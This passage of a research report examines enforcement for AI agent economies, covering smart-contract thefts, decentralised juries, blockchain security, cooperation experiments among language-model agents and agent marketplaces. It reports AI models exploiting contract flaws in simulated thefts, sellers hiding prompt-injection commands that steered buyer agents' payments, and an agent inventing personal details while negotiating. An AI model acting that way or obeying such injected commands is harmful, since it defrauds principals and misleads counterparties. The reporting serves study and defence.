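| Parity wallets, 2017 | About $150 million | Nobody | Money still locked |
| Uranium Finance, 2021 | $53 million | Prosecutors | Exchange closed, conviction in 2026 |
| Mango Markets, 2022 | About $110 million | Token holders, then prosecutors | About $67 million returned, conviction overturned, appeal filed |
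| Cetus, 2025 | $223 million | Sui's validators | $162 million recovered |
| Balancer on Gnosis Chain, 2025 | $9 million | The network's operators | Hard fork to recover the money |

These cases are famous, so they exaggerate how often anyone intervenes. Still, they suggest that the people around a smart contract are unlikely to let a very large loss stand when they can reverse it. These people can impose sanctions, but they are not a standing enforcement institution, because traders cannot count on them in advance. The rescues also depended on delay. The DAO's rules held the ether for weeks and the Cetus thief acted slowly, whereas an AI agent could move stolen money to another blockchain in seconds.

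Intervention is more reliable for payments in dollars. Circle, which issues the USDC token, can freeze USDC at any address, including a smart contract's. Nearly all the money Hodge traced through x402 was in USDC. An escrow contract for AI agents would therefore probably depend on a private enforcer choosing not to freeze its funds, even if nobody could change the contract itself.

### Contracts that nobody had to rescue

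Many smart contracts have never needed an enforcer. The standard contract for "wrapping" ether, which turns it into a token that other programs can handle, is a few dozen lines of code and has no owner. It has operated since 2017 and has usually held billions of dollars' worth of ether. Uniswap's second version, launched in 2020, lets people exchange tokens through contracts whose trading rules nobody can change, and no one has ever carried out a major theft by exploiting its core code.

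Both contracts do simple things with assets already on the blockchain. A Uniswap trade swaps two tokens in a single step, so nobody has to deliver later. The contract doesn't guarantee the tokens' quality, and people have lost plenty of money on Uniswap buying worthless tokens from dishonest promoters. A hotel-price file is more like one of those tokens than like ether, because its value depends on facts the contract doesn't check.

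Governments may also be unable to stop code that nobody can change. In 2022 the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, but its main contracts kept running because nobody could switch them off. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that these contracts were not property the government could block.

Losses from theft are modest compared with the sums that smart contracts hold. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimates that thieves took about $1.1 billion in 2023 from decentralised finance, the services built on such contracts. Users had some $40 billion to $50 billion deposited at the time, so the loss was 2% to 3% in a year. That rate would be terrible for a savings account but is less worrying for a short escrow. If the risk were spread evenly over time, a $500 deposit held for one hour would lose about a seventh of a cent on average. The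 theft estimate includes thefts through stolen passwords and keys, so it overstates the danger from faulty code. It omits fraud in deals that the code carried out exactly as written, which is likely to be the larger problem for agents buying data.

### Jurors paid to agree with each other

Kleros, which began operating on Ethereum in 2018, offers to settle disputes that code cannot judge. A smart contract can hold the $500 and name Kleros as the arbiter. If the buyer complains, both sides submit evidence and the software picks jurors at random from people who have deposited Kleros's own token, with a larger deposit giving a higher chance of selection. The jurors vote, and the contract pays out according to the result. Jurors in the majority earn a fee, while the others lose part of their deposits. Either party can appeal to a larger jury.

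Suppose a juror earns a fee *f* for voting with the majority and loses *s* for voting against it. If the juror has a probability *p* of matching the majority, the expected payment is

*pf* − (1 − *p*)*s* = *p*(*f* + *s*) − *s*.

Because the formula doesn't depend on the truth, a self-interested juror votes for whichever side the others seem likely to choose. The designers assume the truth is the easiest thing for strangers to agree on, which is plausible when the evidence is clear but less so when checking it takes skill.

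Checking also takes time, and a juror whose chance of matching the majority would rise from *p*₀ to *p*₁ gains from it only if it costs less than (*p*₁ − *p*₀)(*f* + *s*). With a $5 fee (*f*), $20 at risk (*s*), and a rise from 60% to 90%, the limit is $7.50. That might cover a quick look at the hotel file, but hardly a call to each hotel. Three such jurors would cost $15 in fees, which is reasonable for a $500 dataset but far too much for a query priced at a tenth of a cent.

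Bribing jurors can be cheap. In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a scheme in which a dishonest seller promises to pay jurors who vote for it, but only if it loses. Suppose the seller in the example above promises $26. If it loses, a juror who voted for it forfeits $20 but collects the bribe, and so gains $6, more than the $5 for voting with the majority. Each juror therefore does better by voting for the seller, whatever the others do. The seller then wins and pays nothing. Appeals make this scheme harder to carry out, but they also make honest disputes more expensive.

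Large token holders are a more practical worry. UMA, a similar system, settles disputed bets for the prediction market Polymarket by a vote of its token holders. In March 2025, UMA ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although neither side had signed one. One holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against users' expectations but gave no refunds.

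Kleros passes all three tests for a standing enforcement institution when the money is already in a contract that carries out its rulings. It operates between disputes, its jurors normally have no stake in the deal, and the loser can't refuse to pay. But it can't force payment from anything outside the contract, such as a seller's other income. In a Mexican rent dispute, an arbitrator adopted a Kleros verdict and a court then enforced the award, which suggests that decentralised arbitration will sometimes need ordinary courts to enforce its rulings.

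### The price of a trustworthy ledger

Even a contract that needs no arbiter depends on people who keep the ledger honest, and somebody has to pay them. The economist Eric Budish analysed this cost for blockchains such as Bitcoin, in which miners compete to add each block of transactions by using computing power. Suppose each block earns the winning miner *P*. Competition pushes the miners' total spending up towards *P* per block. An attacker who wants to rewrite the ledger has to outspend them for a while, at a cost of about α*P*, where α depends on how long the attack takes. If a successful attack would be worth *V*, the ledger is safe only if

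*P* > *V*/α.

The attacker collects *V* once, but users have to pay *P* for every block. If the amount worth stealing from the ledger grows tenfold, users have to pay ten times as much to protect it.

Bitcoin creates 3.125 coins for each block, about every ten minutes. At a price of around $44,000, which fits the figures in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), that comes to nearly $20 million a day. By Budish's formula alone, a day-long attack would be profitable for anyone who stood to gain more than that. Bitcoin has been safer than this suggests, perhaps because, as Budish acknowledges, an attack would also make the attacker's specialised machines nearly worthless.

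Ethereum now uses validators with deposits, as Sui does. If a validator signs two conflicting versions of the ledger, anyone can present both signatures as proof, and the software destroys part of the validator's deposit and expels it. This penalty, called slashing, rises with the number of validators that offend at about the same time. A validator that makes an isolated mistake loses very little, but if the offenders hold a third of all deposits, they can lose their entire deposits. Ostrom's irrigators also started with small fines, but raised them for repeat offenses.

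Budish, Andrew Lewis-Pye and Tim Roughgarden showed in 2024 that slashing can make an attack much more expensive for the attacker without ruining honest participants, provided messages arrive on time and the attacker controls less than two-thirds of the deposits. But slashing works in this case because the offence consists of two signatures that any computer can compare. Slashing a data seller for supplying stale hotel prices would first require someone to judge whether the prices were stale.

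A blockchain's validators are therefore a permanent, paid body that everyone using its contracts relies on. They don't normally judge trades, so they are usually more like a land registry than a court. But Sui's validators also acted as a court when they froze the stolen money.

### AI that finds the flaws

AI models may be better at finding flaws that human attackers have missed, even in contracts that have survived for years. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that ten models, tested on simulated blockchains, had together exploited 207 of 405 contracts that real thieves had robbed since 2020, for about $550 million in simulated thefts. Because some models may have learned about those thefts in training, they were also tested on contracts robbed after their training data ended. The best models took a simulated $4.6 million from those. They also examined 2,849 recently launched contracts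 with no known flaws and found two new flaws, worth $3,694. The search cost $3,476, or $1.22 a contract, so at that point an attacker would barely have broken even.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm reported that GPT-5.3-Codex could exploit 72% of the flawed contracts in another test. GPT-5, released about six months earlier, could exploit 32%. Both tests are now old by AI standards and probably understate what current models can do.

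Developers can use the same models to check a contract before launching it, which should make new contracts safer. But flaws in an old contract can't be fixed if nobody can change its code. Developers who expect stronger models to find new flaws therefore have good reason to give someone the power to pause or replace the code, and that person then has to be trustworthy.

More fundamentally, smart contracts depend on digital signatures. A blockchain treats anyone who can produce a valid signature as the owner, so no contract could distinguish a forger from the owner. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, didn't mention blockchains and saw no immediate threat to the public. They also said that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers,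 do not share the weaknesses, and that both companies would move to them by the first half of 2027. The Rupture Brief notes that Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic-curve mathematics and that it is unclear from the statement whether this is affected.

The statement does not show that anyone can forge a blockchain signature. But a company can order its staff to replace its cryptography, while a blockchain's validators have to agree on a new scheme and millions of owners then have to move their assets to it. Owners who have lost their keys or died cannot do so. A contract that accepts only the old signatures, and that nobody can amend, could not adapt. If forgeries did begin, people would have to decide which transfers were genuine, as they did with The DAO but on a much larger scale.

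### Agents that write the rules

*AgentCity*, published in April 2026, accepts that humans have to remain the judges. In its design, agents propose, debate and vote on rules, then publish them as smart contracts. Ordinary software carries out the work within those contracts. A recorded chain of ownership links every agent to a human principal, who bears the penalties and collects the rewards.

The agents' power to make rules is limited. People write the founding contracts, which no agent can change, and set the minimum deposits and the thresholds for freezing an agent's work. Agents decide budgets, deadlines and quality standards for particular jobs. Four "clerk" agents register members, run the debates, inspect the process and turn the agreed rules into code. The clerks may not vote or hold deposits. If the software detects something suspicious, it can halt the work without waiting for a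 human.

The design rests on a claimed contrast between agents' reasoning, which nobody can inspect, and the contracts they write, which everyone can read. But The DAO's code was also public, and thousands of people had money at stake, yet its flaw remained until someone exploited it. *AgentCity* would check new rules before they take effect, and AI reviewers could make these checks much better than those of 2016, but the agents would also be writing new code all the time. The public record would show only which services did which job and under what terms, not what happened inside each service, so the hotel prices could still be stale.

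*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, an earlier design by one of the same researchers, would require results to be checked before anyone acts on them irreversibly and would send disputes to a "Judicial DAO". It concedes that more theory is needed on when participants would accept that body's decisions. Evidence would also help, but a later paper notes that *AgentCity*, which announces an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents sharing a limited pool of resources, reports no completed evaluation.

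## Do AI agents cooperate in experiments, with and without sanctions?

Since 2024, researchers have had language models fish simulated shared lakes, fund public goods and play prisoner's dilemmas against each other. Some of these experiments have no enforcement, while in others the agents can fine, reward or expel each other, or sign contracts that software carries out. Comparing the two kinds is the most direct way to find out what enforcement adds, though the games are simple and most of the models were small.

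### A shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents running the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see each other's catches and can talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If it takes 70, the 30 tons left grow back to only 60. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently.

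Two other versions applied the same arithmetic to a pasture and to a river that factories pollute. The researchers tried to write instructions that wouldn't nudge the agents towards greed or restraint. The agents could punish one another only by complaining.

A run succeeded if the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o, the best of fifteen models, succeeded in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. More than half of the models never succeeded, and several emptied the lake in the first month. Communication between agents reduced overuse by 21%, and it had also helped in Ostrom's laboratory experiments.

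Piatti and colleagues also tested what happens when a newcomer joins a group. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth arrived, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The number of successful runs fell from 8 to 5, which is weak evidence by itself, but the average catch also fell by nearly half. In one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to fish less.

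These models are very old, and Piatti and colleagues attributed many of the failures to poor foresight. Agents lasted significantly longer when they were instructed to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did. Newer models should be better at working this out unprompted. But an agent that understands this still has a reason to overfish if it expects the others to hold back.

### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

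In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied that temptation with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and the older GPT-4o. They told every agent to maximise its own points and matched the models in every combination. The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price between $2 and $5. A seller always earns more by undercutting the other by a dollar, so self-interested sellers end up at $2.

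When they played only once, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then tried four ways of making cooperation worthwhile:

- **Repetition** kept the same players together, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation** gave each player new partners every round and showed it what they had recently done. A fuller version also showed how their earlier partners had behaved.
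- **Mediation** let players hand their move to a mediator that had announced its plan in advance. It might cooperate for everyone if all the players delegated, and defect for those who had delegated if some did not.
- **Contracting** let players agree on payments to each other that depended on their moves.

The agents drafted the contracts and the mediators' plans, then voted on which to use. A good contract makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators might get 2 each, two defectors 1 each, and a lone defector 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If a contract makes the lone defector pay the cooperator 1.5, both end up with 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then earns less than the 2 from cooperating, and cooperating with a defector earns more than the 1 from defecting.

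The table gives the players' average gain, on a scale where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, simple record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
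| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracting | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

The agents cooperated less under reputation than under repetition, which is bad news for open markets, where partners change often. In theory, reputation could have worked. With these payoffs, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and the experiment used 0.8. Heller and Mohlin showed that seeing two of a partner's past interactions can be enough, and these agents saw three rounds. But most of the models often defected in the first round of the public-goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before anyone had a record to judge.

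After the first round, agents defected at least 80% of the time against a partner that had just defected, as a reputation system requires. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so an agent that had cooperated would have done better under a new name. Because this compares first rounds with later ones, part of the difference may come from trust declining over time. Still, the result suggests that publishing agents' records will not produce cooperation unless agents also know how to reward a good record.

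Contracts and mediators worked best, but both depend on someone to carry them out. In the experiment, software tracked every move, made every payment and followed the mediator's plan exactly, at no cost to the players. Nobody could refuse to pay or dispute what had happened. The results are therefore better evidence of how much reliable enforcement is worth than of whether agents can do without it. A smart contract could do the same job only if the evidence of each move was on the blockchain.

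Contracts also divided the gains unevenly, and enforcing a contract does not help a principal whose agent agreed to bad terms. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what full cooperation would have given it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%, though Claude's results varied a lot between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

The case for doing without an enforcer is stronger when models compete. The researchers simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn most. The average gain fell from 7% to 2% with no mechanism, but rose from 59% to 99% with repeated play, about the same as with contracts and mediators. This is the best experimental evidence that AI agents can keep agreements by themselves, but the agents could neither leave their partners nor change their names. The researchers could not run the same simulation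 for reputation, the mechanism that open markets would rely on.

### From four agents to sixty-four

Thousands of agents may share a website or a payment service. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups by asking each model for a strategy only once and then having it turn the strategy into a program. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 programs, half under instructions to serve the group and half under instructions to be selfish. Each program received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round, so it could not single out a defector.

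The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of higher-earning users. The programs played three games: a public-goods game, a shared resource that grows back, and a "collective risk" game in which everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. The gains below are on a scale from the group's worst possible total to its best.

| Game | Gain, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Gain, groups of 64 | Selfish users, groups of 64 |
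|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 60% | 4% | 89% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 82% | 23% | 91% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 44% | 15% | 81% |

The payoff rule explains much of the decline. In the public-goods game, all contributions were doubled and divided equally, so a contributor got back half of each unit in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups were also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who then earned enough for others to copy them.

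Telling models to write programs that serve the group didn't always solve the problem either. In the shared-resource game, groups of 64 such programs written by Gemini achieved only about half of the possible gain. Programs written by Claude and GPT under the same instructions did much better, so the choice of model matters a good deal.

Willis and colleagues conclude that large populations of agents will need institutions to support cooperation, such as reputation systems, channels for communication or limits on what agents can do. Their experiment supports the need for some institution, but it cannot show how much is needed, because they removed names, conversation and penalties all at once, and restoring any one of them might have been enough. The experiment is a fair model of agents flooding a website that cannot tell them apart, but not of a marketplace where every trader has an account.

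Competition between users worsened outcomes here but improved them in *CoopEval* once a mechanism was in place. The two findings are consistent, because users who copy success will spread whatever behaviour the rules reward. Bad rules therefore probably matter more in a competitive agent economy than in one where users never switch.

### Agents that fine each other

People in experiments often punish cheats at their own expense. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models do the same. Seven agents played a public-goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, they received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. At the start of each round, every agent chose between two groups. Only one group let members spend a token to take three away from another member or to give another member one. When people played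 a similar game, nearly all had moved to the group with sanctions by the end.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

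Llama's agents matched people's contributions while hardly punishing anyone. A reward in this game only moves a token from one player to another, which leaves the group's total unchanged, whereas a punishment destroys four tokens. The possibility of punishment may have led Llama's agents to contribute, but they chose their group, and agents already inclined to contribute may have preferred the one with more options. The o3-mini agents also always chose the group with sanctions, but contributed only about half of their tokens.

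Punishment could also cancel the gains from cooperation. With reasoning set to high, o3-mini agents contributed an average of 12.6 tokens a round. That should have raised their earnings to about 47 tokens, from the 40 that players get if nobody contributes. They earned 37, so sanctions must have destroyed an average of about 10 tokens per agent per round. This was a single run, but Ostrom's groups that could not talk had lost money on fines in much the same way.

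Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that models trained to reason cooperate less than other models, but *CoopEval* found that later models defected in one-off games with or without reasoning. *CoopEval* also told agents to maximise their own points, while the earlier experiment gave them no goal. A purchasing agent has a goal, so *CoopEval* is probably the better guide to commerce.

The most discouraging result on punishment comes from *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026). The paper presents SILICA, a set of tests that compares agents with published results from human experiments, and covers 9,115 runs with twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. In one test, four agents play a public-goods game for ten rounds, again with a multiplier of 1.6. One version of the game also lets agents give up one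 point to take three points away from another player.

In the human experiment that Bin Tareaf used for comparison, the option to punish raised contributions. Among the nine models with enough data for the same comparison, it lowered final-round contributions in four, by as much as 53% of the amount each agent could contribute. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment, though falling contributions may themselves have provoked more punishment. The option to punish is still the likely cause of the decline, because it was the only difference between the two versions of the game. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

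Ostrom's players who couldn't talk at least restrained themselves more when they could fine each other. With these four models, the agents cooperated less when they could penalize each other, and they also lost money on the penalties. Bin Tareaf suggests that the agents understand that they can punish, but respond to being punished in the opposite way to people. It is still unknown whether an agreement would make peer punishment work among agents, as it did in Ostrom's laboratory, because the agents in SILICA couldn't talk to each other.

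### Agents that make rules together

Agreeing on a rule seems to help agents, as it helps people. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated a fishery in which nobody tells the agents how their fishing will affect their earnings. Each round, agents propose norms in ordinary language and vote on which to adopt. They can also see how well some others are doing, and can pay to punish a neighbour.

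Groups with neither the vote nor the information about others lasted about 16 rounds on average, compared with about 21 overall. Information about successful neighbours added little by itself, perhaps because the agents doing best in the short run were often overfishing. The vote helped more. Groups that began with selfish instructions and had only the vote lasted about 38 of a possible 50 rounds.

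The agents could punish each other in all of these versions, so we can't tell from comparing them what punishment contributed. Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off halfway through a separate simulation, and cooperation soon collapsed, but the players were simple programs following fixed rules, not language models.

Elections can help agents cooperate even when the winner has no power to punish. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim. Candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to ruthlessly competitive each propose a plan for the fishery, and the other agents vote. The winner's plan guides the agents but isn't binding. The winner also sees everyone's true catch and reports it to the group, truthfully or not.

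Elected leaders raised the group's total catch by 55% and its survival time by 129%. GovSim groups often collapse early, and large percentage gains are easier to reach from a low base. Still, the leaders fined no one. They supplied a common plan and some monitoring, and a leader who lied or overfished risked losing the next vote. Much of the apparent need for enforcement may be a need for coordination, which is easier to provide.

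In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents can pass binding laws. Five agents share a fishery for 12 rounds. Each needs seven units of fish a round, may save any surplus, and drops out for good if its savings run out. After each harvest, agents can propose laws, written as short programs, that cap catches, impose penalties, transfer savings or expel members. Software tests each proposal and shows voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approves, the software applies the law in every later round. This comes close to a standing enforcer run by the agents, but the experimenter supplied the enforcement software and made it impossible to evade.

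Rehm ran 40 groups in each condition, using eight models. When the lake could yield 50 units a round and the agents needed 35, the power to make laws raised the share of groups that reached the end with nobody starving from 52.5% to 75.0%. The difference is statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.035) but not after correction for the six comparisons made (*p* = 0.211), so it is only tentative evidence that lawmaking helps.

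When the lake shrank until it could yield only 28 units, laws made almost no difference. Only one group in 40 survived intact with laws, and none did without them.

### Why agents voted down the laws that could have saved them

Twenty-eight units are enough for exactly four agents, so a group could have survived by expelling one member in time, and many agents saw this. Agents made 2,171 proposals across all three levels of scarcity. Nearly 17% would have expelled an agent named in the preview, but only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35% of proposals to limit catches.

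In these bills, agents often tried to expel too many members at once. Under the worst scarcity, 91 of the 118 bills that named members to expel named at least two, often including the agent proposing the bill. In a group of five, a bill needs three votes, so if it expels two members and both vote against it, all three of the others have to vote in favour. Agents voted for their own expulsion 6% of the time, and agents whom the bill would have spared voted for it only 18% of the time. Only one of the 91 bills passed. It expelled four of the five members, three of whom had voted for it. That group was the only one to reach the end without starvation.

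Approval also depended on how the bill appeared on the ballot. Rehm kept the law the same but varied when the expulsion would happen. When it was immediate and the preview named the victim, 8% of voters approved, compared with 55% when it would happen only in some future crisis and the preview therefore named nobody. Most voters had noticed the expulsion, since two-thirds mentioned it when they explained their votes. Showing them the full code lowered approval of both versions but didn't eliminate the difference between them.

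This suggests that agents should fix their penalties before anyone knows who will incur them. Ostrom's irrigators set fines for stealing water long before a guard caught any particular farmer. Constitutions and criminal codes also set their rules in advance.

However, expelling a blameless member to save food is not a sanction, and the agents seem to have noticed the difference. When Rehm told voters that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points. The bill met none of those conditions, and the same agents might have voted more readily to expel a proven cheat. The experiment tests whether a group can impose painful decisions on its own members, which is only part of an enforcer's job.

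Rehm also tried changing the conditions under severe scarcity, where 2.5% of groups had survived without starvation. Starting groups with a treasury of 100 units raised that rate to 27.5%, and the surviving groups nearly always got through by sharing the money and keeping all five members. Letting agents reason at greater length also raised the rate to 27.5%, but those groups always survived by shrinking. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised it to 15%, an increase that could be due to chance.

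None of these versions included a neutral decision-maker like Valencia's water court. The voters judged their own cases, and the dictator was one of the five agents that depended on the fish. An experiment with a judge who had no stake in the fishery would be more informative about standing enforcement institutions than anything tried so far.

### How far can these games predict deployed agents?

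SILICA gives good reasons not to treat language models as stand-ins for people. In the first round of the public-goods game, eight of the eleven models with enough data contributed about as much as people do, but by the last round none did. People's contributions usually decline as the game goes on, while seven of the eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people typically cooperate 20% to 50% of the time. No model fell within that range, and most cooperated nearly always.

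Some factors seem to affect cooperation in the same direction in agents as in people. Agents cooperated more when they could talk, agree on a rule or keep the same partner, and less in larger groups. Peer punishment is the main exception so far. Even where the direction matches, we can't infer much about the size of an effect in agents from its size in people.

Small changes to the instructions can also outweigh the effect of the rules. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B, and asking Qwen3-8B to think step by step cut it by 99 points. About half of the changes to what agents were told made a significant difference, while most changes to layout alone did not. In Rehm's fishery under severe scarcity, agents accepted their own expulsion 91% of the time when given a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time when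 given one about self-interest.

This sensitivity makes results hard for researchers to trust, but it also gives principals a way to control their agents. A firm can tell its purchasing agent to be fair or to win, and in a competitive market it will probably keep whichever instruction earns more. The behaviour that survives in an agent economy will therefore depend on which behaviour is profitable, and enforcement affects that. How cooperative a model is by nature may be the wrong question to ask.

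Another difficulty is that models' training data includes descriptions of these games. To separate memory from calculation, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour no longer made sense. In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating was the better choice in every round. Qwen3-32B cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32% of the final rounds, as a player might in the ordinary game, where the other player cannot retaliate after the last round.

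The results were stranger in a bargaining game where one player offers a split of 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Refusing normally earns nothing, but in Bin Tareaf's version it earned 40 points, so a sensible player would refuse any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models did this consistently. Another accepted every offer, including offers of 10 points. Yet another started refusing low offers, but only those below about a third of the total, which is the threshold people tend to use in the ordinary game.

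Researchers have tried to make the games harder to recognise. Tewolde and colleagues removed the games' names and disguised the actions, and Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs. A capable model may still recognise a prisoner's dilemma from its numbers. Agents that buy hotel data will face situations much less like textbook games, so cooperation learned from textbooks may not appear there.

The models tested are another limitation. Bin Tareaf used models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and warns that the results don't establish how frontier models behave. The other experiments mostly used models that were cheap or are now outdated. In SILICA, the only model trained to reason was also the only one that responded correctly to the changed bargaining game. This is a single case, but it fits *CoopEval*, where most agents justified their choices by their own payoffs and cooperated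 once it was in their interest. If stronger models follow incentives more closely, they will behave more like the self-interested players of game theory than like Ostrom's farmers. Game theory would then be a better guide to their behaviour than experiments on humans or small models.

The games also leave out much of what makes enforcement hard. No agent could return under a new name to escape its record. The software recorded every move correctly, so a seller could not pass off old data as new, and every penalty could be collected. These omissions make cooperation look easier than it would be in an open market. But the games also leave out things that make cooperation easier, since a real agent has a principal who can be sued, may care about the firm's reputation, and can switch the agent off when it misbehaves.

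The rates of cooperation and collapse in these experiments are therefore poor forecasts of what will happen in real economies. If a simulated fishery collapses in half of all runs, it does not follow that half of all agent markets will fail. Comparisons within a single experiment deserve more weight, because the conditions being compared share the same models, instructions and artificial setting. By that standard, the best-supported findings are that changing partners weakens cooperation among agents, that large anonymous groups do much worse than small ones, and that terms that someone reliably carries out work better than reputation.

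## What have marketplace experiments with AI agents shown?

Marketplace experiments can include sellers who misdescribe their goods and customers who pay more because sellers collude, both of which are absent from simulated fisheries. Since late 2025, researchers have had AI agents haggle over real snowboards, order from simulated restaurants and run rival vending machines. Some of these markets guaranteed that every deal would be carried out, so they are evidence about bargaining more than enforcement. In others, the agents could cheat, and many did.

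### Real goods and a guaranteed exchange

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the AI company ran in December 2025 for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. The company's model, Claude, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the answers became the instructions for that person's agent. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings on the company's messaging system, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting anyone. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

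This was one of four markets run in parallel, and the only one in which goods changed hands. In this market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models available. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus got sellers $2.68 more on average and saved buyers $2.45. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

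The participants didn't notice thejump in results between models, rating the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its results.

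In Anthropic's follow-up experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

A bad bargain is not a breach. An institution that holds people to their agreements would have held the bike's owner to $38.

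Project Deal also could not show whether agents or their principals keep agreements when they could gain by breaking them. Anthropic ran the venue, supplied the money and promised participants that the exchanges would take place. A seller who kept the snowboard after agreeing to sell it would have had to explain this to a colleague and an employer. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Even so, one agent invented details about having just moved house while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with a dog. That was harmless in an office, but invented details about goods for sale would mislead buyers.

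### A market with a central cashier

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a larger market at Microsoft with simulated customers and businesses. The bigger of its two versions has 100 customers, who each want to buy a particular meal or hire a contractor for a particular job, and 300 businesses that compete to supply them. Each customer's agent searches a catalogue, questions the businesses' agents and pays for one of the offers it receives. All messages and payments go through a central program.

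The agents can search, send messages, make offers, pay and read replies, but they cannot claim a refund or leave a review. The central program ensures that payments arrive, much like an x402 facilitator, but it does not punish a business that lied to get the order. Also, no customer returns with a memory of past orders, so a dishonest business has no reputation to lose.

When given the three businesses that best matched each request, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They had more trouble with dishonest sellers, early offers and long lists of businesses.

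Bansal and colleagues had some businesses claim false awards, invent reviews or warn that rivals' food was contaminated. Others hid commands in their descriptions telling customers' agents to choose them (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the more forceful hidden commands sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and hidden commands often led agents using these models to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

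Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to fool, and GPT-4o both took the first offer every time in some tests. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but even in its best test it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Taking the first offer is harmless if all the offers are equally good, but it rewards businesses for replying quickly instead of offering more.

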